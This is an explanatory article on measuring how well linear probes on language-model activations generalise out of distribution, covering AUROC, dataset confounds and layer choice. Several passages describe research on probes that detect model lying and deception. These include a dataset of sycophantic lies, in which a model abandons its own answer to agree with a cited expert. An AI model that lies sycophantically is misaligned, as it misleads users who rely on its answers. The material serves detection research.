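# Out-of-distribution AUROC of linear probes: measuring whether a concept probe generalises

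## What the out-of-distribution AUROC of a probe measures

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Its out-of-distribution AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well its scores rank examples from a dataset it was not trained on. A value of 1 means that every true statement scores above every false one. At 0.5 the ranking is no better than chance, and below 0.5 false statements tend to score above true ones.

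Researchers compute out-of-distribution AUROC because a probe's result on its own dataset usually overstates how well it generalises. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for truth and lying on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes all had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out data from the dataset they were trained on. But probes trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lying, one of which is telling users what they already believe.

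### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information therefore flows only forward, which matters when choosing which token to probe. In "The earth is round", the vector for "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the vector for "round" can contain a judgement about the whole sentence.

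The updates are additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. For token $t$ after layer $\ell$,

$$h_{\ell,t} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} o_{k,t},$$

where $e_t$ is the initial vector and $o_{k,t}$ is the contribution of layer $k$. The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; in Llama-3.3-70B it has 8,192. Information that one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 30 may pick up something the model computed at layer 10.

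To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves one activation per example from a chosen layer (at one token, or averaged over several), and fits a classifier to the saved vectors. The model itself does not change. The commonest classifier is logistic regression, which looks for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b, \qquad P(\text{positive}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(h)}}$$

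gives high probabilities to the positive examples and low ones to the negative examples. The number $s(h)$ is the score. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score says how far an activation lies along that direction, up to a shift and a change of units.

### From scores to an AUROC

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

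Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false statements the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statements at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three false ones, which gives six pairs. The true statement at 0.4 outscores the false ones at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.6, which adds two. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.889.

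The name comes from a curve that radar engineers devised during the Second World War. Lowering a threshold from above the highest score traces the curve. With the same six scores, each true statement the threshold passes raises the true positive rate (the share of positives above the threshold) by a third and moves the curve up. Each false statement raises the false positive rate by a third and moves the curve right. Here the curve goes up twice, right once at height 2/3, up once more, then right twice at height 1. The area under it is 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, which is again 8/9. The area equals the pairwise probability because each step to the right is one negative example, and the height at that step is the share of positives that outscore it.

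AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores, or multiplying them all by 100, leaves it at 0.889. The constant $b$ and the length of $w$ therefore have no effect on a probe's AUROC, so any explanation of a good or bad result has to come from the direction of $w$ and the test data.

This indifference to shifts is the main reason for preferring AUROC to accuracy when the data change. Take the six scores above and call everything over 0.5 true: four of the six answers are right. Now suppose that a new dataset, because of its style or its length, pushes every score up by 0.5. All six land above the threshold and accuracy drops to 50%, although the probe separates true from false exactly as well as before. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose AUROC partly on this ground, since no threshold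 is comparable between the training distribution and a new one. (Somebody who wants to use the probe as a detector still has to find a threshold, and the AUROC does not supply it.)

An AUROC well below 0.5 is a different kind of failure from one near 0.5. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, one probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It was trained on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. With an AUROC of 0.28, the probe ranks about 72% of pairs in the wrong order, and reversing the sign of $w$ would raise the AUROC to 0.72. The direction therefore does track something related to truth on the new data, but with the opposite sign. How far an AUROC must be from 0.5 to be worth interpreting depends on the number of examples and on the scores of arbitrary directions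 on the same data.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the transfer table

In-distribution (ID) testing uses held-out examples from the same dataset the probe was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses a different dataset, labelled for the same concept or a related one. "Distribution" here refers to the probe's training data. The language model's own training data is much larger and may include plenty of text like the OOD dataset.

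An in-distribution result cannot show whether a probe tracks the concept or something correlated with it. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow an example from image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can be very accurate using only the ground. A photograph of a cow on a beach will expose this, but held-out photographs from the same collection will not, because they contain the same coincidence.

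The new dataset can differ from the old one in topic, in grammar, or in what counts as a positive example. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a study of how much access an outside auditor of a model needs, varies the last of these. For training, the study defines a lie as a wrong answer that a model gives when told to deceive, on a statement it otherwise gets right. The auditors then score the same probes on up to three other lying scenarios to test whether they detect lying in general or only the kind in the training set.

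With several datasets, researchers usually train one probe on each and test every probe on all of them. The resulting grid of AUROCs is the transfer table. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, built one from seven question-answering datasets, where the probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The seven diagonal cells are ID results, and the other 42 are OOD. Probes transferred fairly well among three datasets of general factual questions and poorly to or from biology and arithmetic. The rows are the test datasets and the columns are the training datasets. Other papers do the reverse, and the table need not be symmetric, so it is worth checking the orientation before reading it.

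A cell is also hard to interpret without the diagonal cell for the same test dataset. An AUROC of 0.70 is a large loss if a probe trained on that dataset reaches 0.98, but a small one if such a probe reaches only 0.72. Azizian and colleagues report these differences in a second grid.

AUROC is also commonly used to measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and a literature search for "out-of-distribution AUROC" will return both uses. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) scored each input by the probability that a classifier gave to its top answer. With small photographs of objects as the familiar class and photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.95. In the probe literature, all the test examples come from the new dataset, and the two classes are, for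 example, true and false statements, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might be unable to tell apart.

### Where the question came from

Researchers first used probes to compare layers, without requiring them to transfer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of image-recognition networks and likened these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, but a linear classifier can extract it more easily. That ease of extraction is still all that a probe measures directly. The test pictures came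 from the same collection as the training pictures, so these were ID results.

Transfer became the main concern when researchers began probing language models for truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to classify statements as true or false. The statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth to check that the classifier had learned something that wasn't specific to one subject. Its accuracy was fairly high.

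Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment on LLaMA-30B, with a seventh dataset added, and then made a very small change to the test. They inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and flipping the label. Accuracy on the scientific facts went as follows:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
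| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

For the first two columns of results, the training data contained neither the facts nor any set of negated statements. For the last column, it contained the facts in their positive form and 550 negated statements about companies, but this helped only a little.

These probes were not linear, and their accuracies cannot be converted into AUROCs, but the accuracies still give some information about ranking. About half the negated statements were true. With balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.373 means the probe labelled false statements as true more often than it labelled true statements as true. A misplaced threshold could not cause this if the probe ranked the statements well.

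The probes may instead have detected how probable the text was, an explanation that Marks and Tegmark (2023) explore in *The Geometry of Truth*. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlates with its truth at 0.85. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because France is still the country the model rates most likely after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked text probability would therefore appear to detect truth on the first set but tend to score false statements above true ones on the second. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes on non-factual text, labelled by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. Those probes did well on datasets where true statements tend to be likely, and worse than chance on some where they do not.

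Plausibility does not explain all of the results, however. Linear probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish–English word translations in the two larger models they tried. Adding opposite statements to the training data also improved transfer on average. *Truth is Universal* later introduced a classifier designed to overcome the negation failure, and it reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. Negation was one repairable case of a wider problem, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) still describe probe transfer as "notoriously brittle" in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

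### Two questions behind one number

People bring two questions to an OOD AUROC, and the same value can settle one while leaving the other open.

Engineers mostly want to know whether a probe will work on new data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes that flag attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, reports that robustness to distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers. If the test dataset resembles the data the probe will be used on, it matters little to engineers which features the probe relies on. A high OOD AUROC then suggests that the probe will work, and a low one is a reason to retrain it.

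The other question is whether the model holds one general representation of the concept or a separate one for each kind of case. A high AUROC is weaker evidence on this than it seems, because "true" and "commonly believed" coincide on nearly every statement that a researcher can label with confidence, as Levinstein and Herrmann stress. A probe for either could therefore transfer across all the available datasets. Low AUROCs are ambiguous too. Azizian and colleagues took theirs as evidence that the representation of truth differs from task to task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues object that a probe may fail to transfer because its training data did not single out the general direction, even though the model has one. Their evidence is a single probe, trained on all their datasets together, which scored well on each one, including the kinds of lying where the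 other probes had failed.

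## Choosing the datasets to train and test on

The term "out of distribution" (OOD) doesn't specify how the test data differ from the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann inserted negations, which changed very little in each sentence. Other researchers change the topic or the task, or have the model write the text. These are all OOD tests, and a probe can do well on one and fail another.

| What changes | Example of training data | Example of test data |
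|---|---|---|
| Topic | Statements about cities | Statements about chemical elements |
| Wording | "The earth orbits the sun" | "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" |
| Answer format | The letter of a multiple-choice option | A full sentence |
| Length | Answers of two words | Answers of forty words |
| Language | Statements in English | The same statements in Spanish |
| Task | Answering questions | Summarising articles |
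| Author | Sentences by a researcher or another model | Answers by the model under study |
| User's expectation | The user asks for a fact | The user asks for a falsehood |

Real datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, going from trivia questions to news summaries changes the task, topic and length, so you can't tell from the AUROC which change caused a drop.

The choice of distribution shift can decide the result. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested difference-of-means probes, whose direction is the mean activation of one class minus that of the other, on eleven datasets, some about breaches of regulations and others about harmful content. When they left one dataset out of training, AUROC on the held-out dataset averaged 0.728. When they left out a whole family, so that a probe trained on harmful content was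 tested on regulatory cases or the reverse, AUROC fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48). The first test alone would have made the probes look fairly general.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed work on probes since 2024 and found that 54% of the papers tested only one type of distribution shift. No two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets. Some of the disagreement about whether probes generalise may therefore come from differences in how they were tested.

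### Five settings, from near to far

To compare probes on a common scale, Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a library of fixed training and test sets. Its probes predict how correct a model's answer is. Each test dataset comes with five training sets of 1,800 examples, ordered from nearest to furthest from the test dataset. The second column below lists the training sets for SciQ, a collection of science questions. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets with short answers, about two words on average.

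| Setting | Training data for SciQ | Mean | SciQ | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | SciQ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Leave-one-out | Nine other datasets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
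| One dataset, different task | SamSum (summaries of chats) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

These numbers are not AUROCs. An automatic scorer grades each answer between 0 and 1 by its agreement with a reference answer, so there are no positive and negative classes to rank. Stacey and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. They discard answers one by one, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and track the average correctness of the rest. With $A$ for the area under that curve,

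$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where the oracle discards the worst answers first. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a negative value is worse than random. A PRR of 0.46 is therefore well above chance, while an AUROC of 0.46 would be slightly below it.

The probe is a small four-layer neural network, not a linear probe, and it reads a middle layer of the language model (the same network did worse on the last layer). The pattern probably holds for linear probes too. In a smaller comparison, averaged over two language models, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent scored 0.24 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.26 after training on a different task, compared with 0.29 and 0.25 for the network.

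The mean falls by more than a quarter at the first step, the mildest of the four OOD tests. After that the decline isn't steady. Training on one dataset of the same task gave a lower mean than training on datasets of a different task, although it was supposed to be the closer setting. TriviaQA's score falls at every step, and most of the dip in the mean comes from CoQA, where the probe trained on medical questions scored 0.03. CoQA's questions form conversations and SamSum consists of chats, so the text from the "different task" may have been more similar to CoQA than the medical questions were. This is a guess, but Stacey and colleagues warn that their settings mix diversity, length, domain and difficulty.

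Chance also affects the scores in the table, since each comes from one training run. Repeating the SciQ experiment with five random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.10 in the setting with several datasets of a different task, and 0.05 for an average over three datasets. The difference between 0.35 and 0.32 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the dip to 0.26 is only moderately certain. But the drop from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.46 is much larger than this noise.

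The probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training, had a PRR of 0.57 on the same three datasets. The probe scored higher than this baseline only in-distribution.

On datasets with longer answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 in-distribution to between 0.03 and 0.12 elsewhere. Much of this depends on how the researchers graded the answers. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the probe scored 0.39 in-distribution, 0.04 for leave-one-out and 0.19 for a different task when the automatic scorer graded the answers. When OpenAI's GPT-5 graded them for both training and testing, the scores were 0.69, 0.31 and 0.46. The texts were the same, so any description of a dataset pair should include the source of the labels.

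### Datasets built for the purpose

Existing benchmarks differ in many ways, so some researchers write their own. Ying and colleagues built three collections for their truth and lying probes.

The first, FLEED, covers fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. For each type except the ethical one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote several hundred true claims and then falsified them in varied ways, such as adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. For example, "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" became "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes". Removing poor items by hand left about 600 true and 600 false claims per type. In these four sets, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the claim, so moving from one set to another changes the kind of truth and the subject but not the format. In the ethical items, which come from an older dataset,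 the user instead describes an action and the assistant replies that it is or is not wrong.

Varying how claims are falsified makes it harder for a probe to rely on the word "not", but the word is still evidence that a claim is false, because directly negating a true claim always produces a false one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that text written by a model may contain spurious features. They also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variance and found true and false claims intermixed. This rules out a large, obvious difference between the classes, but a probe can still use a cue that accounts for little of the variance.

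The second collection tests sycophantic lying, in which the model gives the answer the user favours. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions from science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding the biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who names a preferred answer. Suppose the model first picks A for the integral of $x^2$. If the expert prefers D and the model now answers D, its new answer is a lie. In the paired honest example, the expert prefers A and the model answers A.

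The model agrees with the expert in both versions, so the label can't be inferred from the agreement, the question or the biography. The label depends on an earlier answer that appears nowhere in the text. Deferring to an expert may not be lying, particularly if the model was unsure. The researchers partly addressed this by keeping only cases in which the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases where that answer was correct led to similar results. The model deferred on just 8.5% of the questions, so building a dataset like this takes many questions.

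FLEED and the sycophantic set differ in more than the kind of lie. FLEED's claims are ready-made text inserted as the assistant's reply, while the sycophantic answers are the model's own. The sets also differ in format, difficulty and the user's stated opinion. The FLEED probes fail on the sycophantic set, but that doesn't by itself show which of these differences caused the failure.

For the third collection, the expectation-inverted set, Ying and colleagues put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before existing true and false statements. A true statement such as "The earth orbits the sun" then counts as the lie. In ordinary data the true statement is also the expected one, but here the false statement is expected. Because the labels in this set are exactly the reverse of truth, a probe trained on it alone can succeed by detecting true statements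 and ignoring the instruction. Researchers have to add ordinary statements to the training data to find a direction for broken expectations.

### Labels that the wording gives away

Activations carry information about a text's wording and form as well as its meaning. If any of these correlates with the label, a probe can use it. Researchers measure this risk by training a classifier without using the language model's activations.

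Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a logistic regression six features of each answer, without the question: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their length, and the variety of vocabulary. Sadhu and colleagues did something similar for compliance benchmarks, where cases are labelled by whether they break a rule. They gave their classifier the words each case contains, without their order or the rule.

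| Dataset | Labels | Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Accurate or made-up answers | Six surface features | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Accurate or made-up medical answers | Six surface features | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True or false answers | Six surface features | 0.715 |
| PIQA | Sensible or wrong solutions to everyday tasks | Six surface features | 0.509 |
| DynaBench | Compliance | Words | 0.982 |
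| AIReg-Bench | Compliance | Words | 0.957 |
| OmniCompliance | Compliance | Words | 0.896 |
| FlexBench | Compliance | Words | 0.802 |
| IFEval | Compliance with instructions | Words | 0.574 |

The cue in HaluEval QA is mostly length, with made-up answers averaging 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. In TruthfulQA, whose questions concern popular misconceptions, the cue is mostly negation, because a true answer often has to deny something. Without the negation features, the AUROC drops to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the cues, which cut the dataset from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUROC to 0.528.

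They also tested whether probes use these cues, since a cue can be present in the data without a probe relying on it. They wrote 131 new pairs on the same misconceptions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, contained the hedges and opened with the negation. Then they trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations of nine models, using the full TruthfulQA. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine classifiers picked the true answer less than half the time, and the one on Llama-3.2-3B did so only 26.7% of the time. Training on the cleaned dataset raised that to 45.0%, while training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the gain came from the cleaning. The original classifier had scored 63.4% on 131 pairs with natural wording, so testing on those pairs alone would not have revealed the problem.

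Deleting an obvious cue to the label may not be enough. Each case in OmniCompliance has a field for the outcome, which can reveal the label directly, for example by mentioning a fine for privacy violations. When Sadhu and colleagues removed this field and refitted their probe, its mean AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description carried nearly the same information.

The strictest standard comes from research on whether a model saw a benchmark during training, where the probe has to separate seen items from unseen ones. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) requires that, if the model has seen neither set, a reader who has only the text should do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Splits by date fail because later texts have different topics and vocabulary. On several popular benchmarks of this kind, classifiers that never query the model have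 reached high AUROCs. Sets from different websites fail for a similar reason. Randomly assigning items to the two sets before training satisfies the requirement exactly.

For a concept such as truth, no dataset can fully prevent the text from revealing the label, since an informed reader can tell true statements from false ones. The baseline therefore has to be a classifier restricted to features that shouldn't determine the label, such as length or the number of negations. These features are harder to separate from the concept when the concept is harmful content, because the words are part of what makes a text harmful. A high text-only AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the probe relies on shallow cues, but it does mean that a high probe AUROC on the same data isn't evidence that the probe avoids them.

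### Length

Length deserves separate treatment when the model writes its own text, because models tend to write more when they get something wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that reason at length before answering and found that, across four benchmarks, the number of generated tokens alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.686.

To remove this advantage, they sorted the answers into ten equally large bins by token count, computed the AUROC within each bin, and averaged the ten results weighted by bin size. Every comparison is then between answers of similar length. Token count itself fell to 0.524. The researchers also applied the procedure to linear probes, each trained on one benchmark and tested on that benchmark and the three others:

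| Model | Same benchmark | Same, length-matched | Other benchmarks | Other, length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.649 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.659 | 0.616 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

Length doesn't explain why the probes transfer badly, since a large gap between the same benchmark and the others remains after matching. But it distorts individual results in both directions. On Gemma 4, a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.711 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, which looks like decent transfer. With length matched it was 0.461. On Magistral, a probe trained on olympiad mathematics went the other way on TriviaQA, from 0.465 to 0.621. (The individual cells are noisy. Gemma 4 got 89% of MMLU-Pro right, so each bin contained on average no more than about eleven wrong answers.)

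Difference-of-means probes transferred somewhat better than the linear probes in the table on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with length-matched transfer AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.631, and about as well on Magistral, with 0.624. Braun and colleagues' own method needs no labelled examples. It combines the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions with the answer's alignment with U-Space, a small set of directions derived from words for doubt and certainty. Its length-matched AUROCs on the three models were 0.684, 0.710 and 0.683. A correctness probe that scores below this method on a new benchmark has gained little from its labels.

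Matching on length is the right correction for a claim about what the activations contain beyond length. But if a model reasons for longer because a question is hard, length is real evidence that the answer may be wrong, and a deployed detector may as well use it.

### Checks for a pair of datasets

A text-only baseline should be trained and tested on the same datasets as the probe. A textual cue that exists only in the training data tends to lower the probe's OOD AUROC. A cue that predicts the same label in both datasets raises it, and one that predicts opposite labels can push it below 0.5. The word "not" could have this last effect between FLEED, where it suggests a false claim, and TruthfulQA, where it suggests a true one. Auditing each dataset separately would reveal the cue but not its effect on transfer.

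A paper should also report the baseline for each pair of training and test data. In Sadhu and colleagues' leave-one-out test, a classifier based on word frequencies averaged 0.728, the same as the probe. But on OmniCompliance without the outcome field, the probe scored 0.783 and the word classifier 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word classifier 0.865. The equal averages obscure that the activations clearly added something on the first dataset and that the probe missed information available from the words alone on the second.

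Matched pairs remove many cues at the source, provided that the cue appears equally often on both sides. For negation this takes four sentences:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris is in France (true) | Paris is not in France (false) |
| Japan | Paris is in Japan (false) | Paris is not in Japan (true) |

Only the combination of the country and the "not" predicts the label here. Sadhu and colleagues built a compliance test on the same principle, which pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. The fast detectors they tried, including probes, were more reliable at picking up a general sense of violation than at combining the rule with the scenario. On existing benchmarks, deleting the rule had left the detectors' accuracy unchanged.

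When exact pairs are impossible, as with answers the model generates freely, researchers can at least match the two classes on length by binning, and report the AUROC with and without this matching. Each bin needs enough examples of both classes, so a small test set may allow only three or four bins.

Both members of a pair should go on the same side of any split between training and test data. Otherwise some test sentences will be nearly copies of training sentences, which makes the in-distribution AUROC unreliable as a ceiling. Namjoo and colleagues keep each question's two answers together for this reason. Overlap between datasets also needs checking, because some benchmarks reuse examples from others. HaluBench, a collection for detecting made-up answers, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA, including the labels. A probe trained on HaluEval QA and tested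 on HaluBench would therefore be tested mostly on in-distribution data.

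## Choosing the layer and the tokens

After choosing the datasets, a researcher has to decide which layer and tokens to read activations from. These choices often change the OOD result a lot but the in-distribution (ID) result only a little.

### What changes with depth

A probe can only use what the model has computed by the layer it reads. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly describes the token itself and its near neighbours, so a probe there can use little besides wording. Because later activations usually still contain what earlier layers added, in-distribution AUROC tends to rise over the early layers and then level off.

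The layers on this plateau look interchangeable. Bajwa and Poesio probed Llama-3.1-8B for deception and got a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 (of 32), and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest score, but the scores give almost no reason to expect it to transfer better than layer 18. The probe could rely on wording at one layer and on the concept at another, and the ID scores would look the same.

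The same rule gave layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for "high stakes", meaning conversations where a bad answer could do real harm. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. That may be right, but for deception, layers 19 and 20 scored almost as well as layer 12, so part of the difference in chosen layers comes from the rule.

The last layers have a different disadvantage. The model predicts the next token from the final vector, so much of the variation there reflects which token comes next. This depends heavily on the format and the task, which often change between datasets.

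Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, measured sensitivity to such changes in image-recognition networks. For each layer and each group of pictures, they compared the mean squared distance between training and test pictures with the distance among the training pictures themselves:

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(\text{train},\text{test})}{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(\text{train},\text{train})}\,\right|.$$

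A value of 0 means the test pictures are no further from the training pictures than the training pictures are from each other. For groups that were rare in training, sensitivity was much higher just before the network's output than at intermediate layers.

Linear classifiers showed a similar pattern. On celebrity portraits, a classifier using the last layer's features had 56.0% accuracy on its worst group, while one using the best intermediate layer had 82.0%. Both were trained only on the original training data. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, the figures were 79.4% and 87.1%. The gains were smaller, about 0.3 to 5 percentage points, when the pictures were noisy or in another style.

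These results are only an analogy for language models. They are accuracies, so a badly placed threshold could account for some of the difference. The networks were also trained on the same pictures as the classifiers, so their last layers had specialised in that distribution, whereas a language model's last layer specialises in next-token prediction.

### Layer sweeps in language models

Stacey and colleagues ran the most extensive sweep, using six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The scores below are prediction-rejection ratios for their small neural network probe, averaged over the models and three question-answering datasets. A random ranking scores 0.

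| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Moving the probe from the middle to the last layer lowers the in-distribution score by only 0.04, but removes three quarters of the score after training on a different task. The difference was even larger in the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with short answers. After different-task training, the middle layer scored 0.35 and the last layer −0.14, although their in-distribution scores were 0.63 and 0.54. Some of this difference is due to chance. The last layer's score on SciQ was −0.33 in a single run, but averaged −0.02 over five runs, with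 a standard deviation of 0.18. It's safer to conclude that the last layer transferred at about chance level than that it reversed the ranking.

ID scores are more useful for choosing a layer in this sweep than in the deception experiment, where they plateaued. Choosing each model's layer by its ID score would have given the best available different-task score in four of the six models, and a score at most 0.09 below the best in the other two. The ID scores in this sweep are far below 1 and have a visible peak. ID scores are a poor guide mainly when many layers are tied near 1, which is common for simple true and false statements.

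Changing the layer doesn't fix every failure. On PubMedQA, which has long answers, the leave-one-out score averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B was negative at all eight depths.

Ying and colleagues instead chose their layer by how well probes transferred between domains. They trained logistic regression probes at every fifth of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and computed the mean cross-domain AUROC on their FLEED sets of true and false claims. They then compared types of probe and ways of handling tokens at the five best layers, and chose layer 33. For the other models, they kept the rest of the design and tuned only the layer. An intermediate layer was best in every model, and the base and chat versions had the same best layer, although AUROC fell more steeply in the late layers of the base models.

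Transfer between FLEED and sycophantic lying followed a different curve. In most models it had two peaks, one in the middle layers and one late. The best layer for transfer among factual claims may therefore not be the best for transfer to sycophantic lying. A probe that fails on a new kind of data at one layer may succeed at another, so it's worth checking the whole curve before concluding that nothing transfers.

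Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers, and the probe had to predict whether that word was correct. They plotted transfer at every layer from the tenth upwards, but chose the layer for their main results using held-out TriviaQA data only. For their small neural network, the AUROCs at the chosen layers were:

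| Model | Layer | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

All three layers are near the middle of their models. The layer's effect also depends on how much of the activation the probe can use. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe restricted to the 576 directions with the largest training activations ranked PopQA answers better than chance at all 16 layers from 10 to 25. With 32 directions, it did so at only seven.

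ID scores can be a poor guide to out-of-distribution performance. The difference-of-means probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on the TriviaQA data used to choose the layer, but 0.67 on both HaluEval and PopQA. The PopQA figure needs some caution because the automatic grader marked requests for clarification as wrong, and Qwen made them in 15.6% of its PopQA responses, compared with just over 1% on TriviaQA.

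### Combining layers

One way to avoid betting on a single layer is to use all of them. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, did this for probes that detect unsafe prompts, using nine models and seven safety benchmarks. They fitted a logistic regression at each layer and then a second one that weights the layers' scores:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell \left(w_\ell^\top z_\ell + b_\ell\right) + b,$$

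where $z_\ell$ is the standardised activation at layer $\ell$. The result is still a linear probe, but on one long vector made by joining the activations of all the layers.

Geometry-Lite itself is more elaborate. At each layer it also measures how close the prompt is to the average safe and unsafe prompt and to its nearest neighbours, and then it summarises how these measurements behave across the layers. Mean AUROCs were as follows:

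| Probe | In-distribution | Left-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| All layers, difference of means | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

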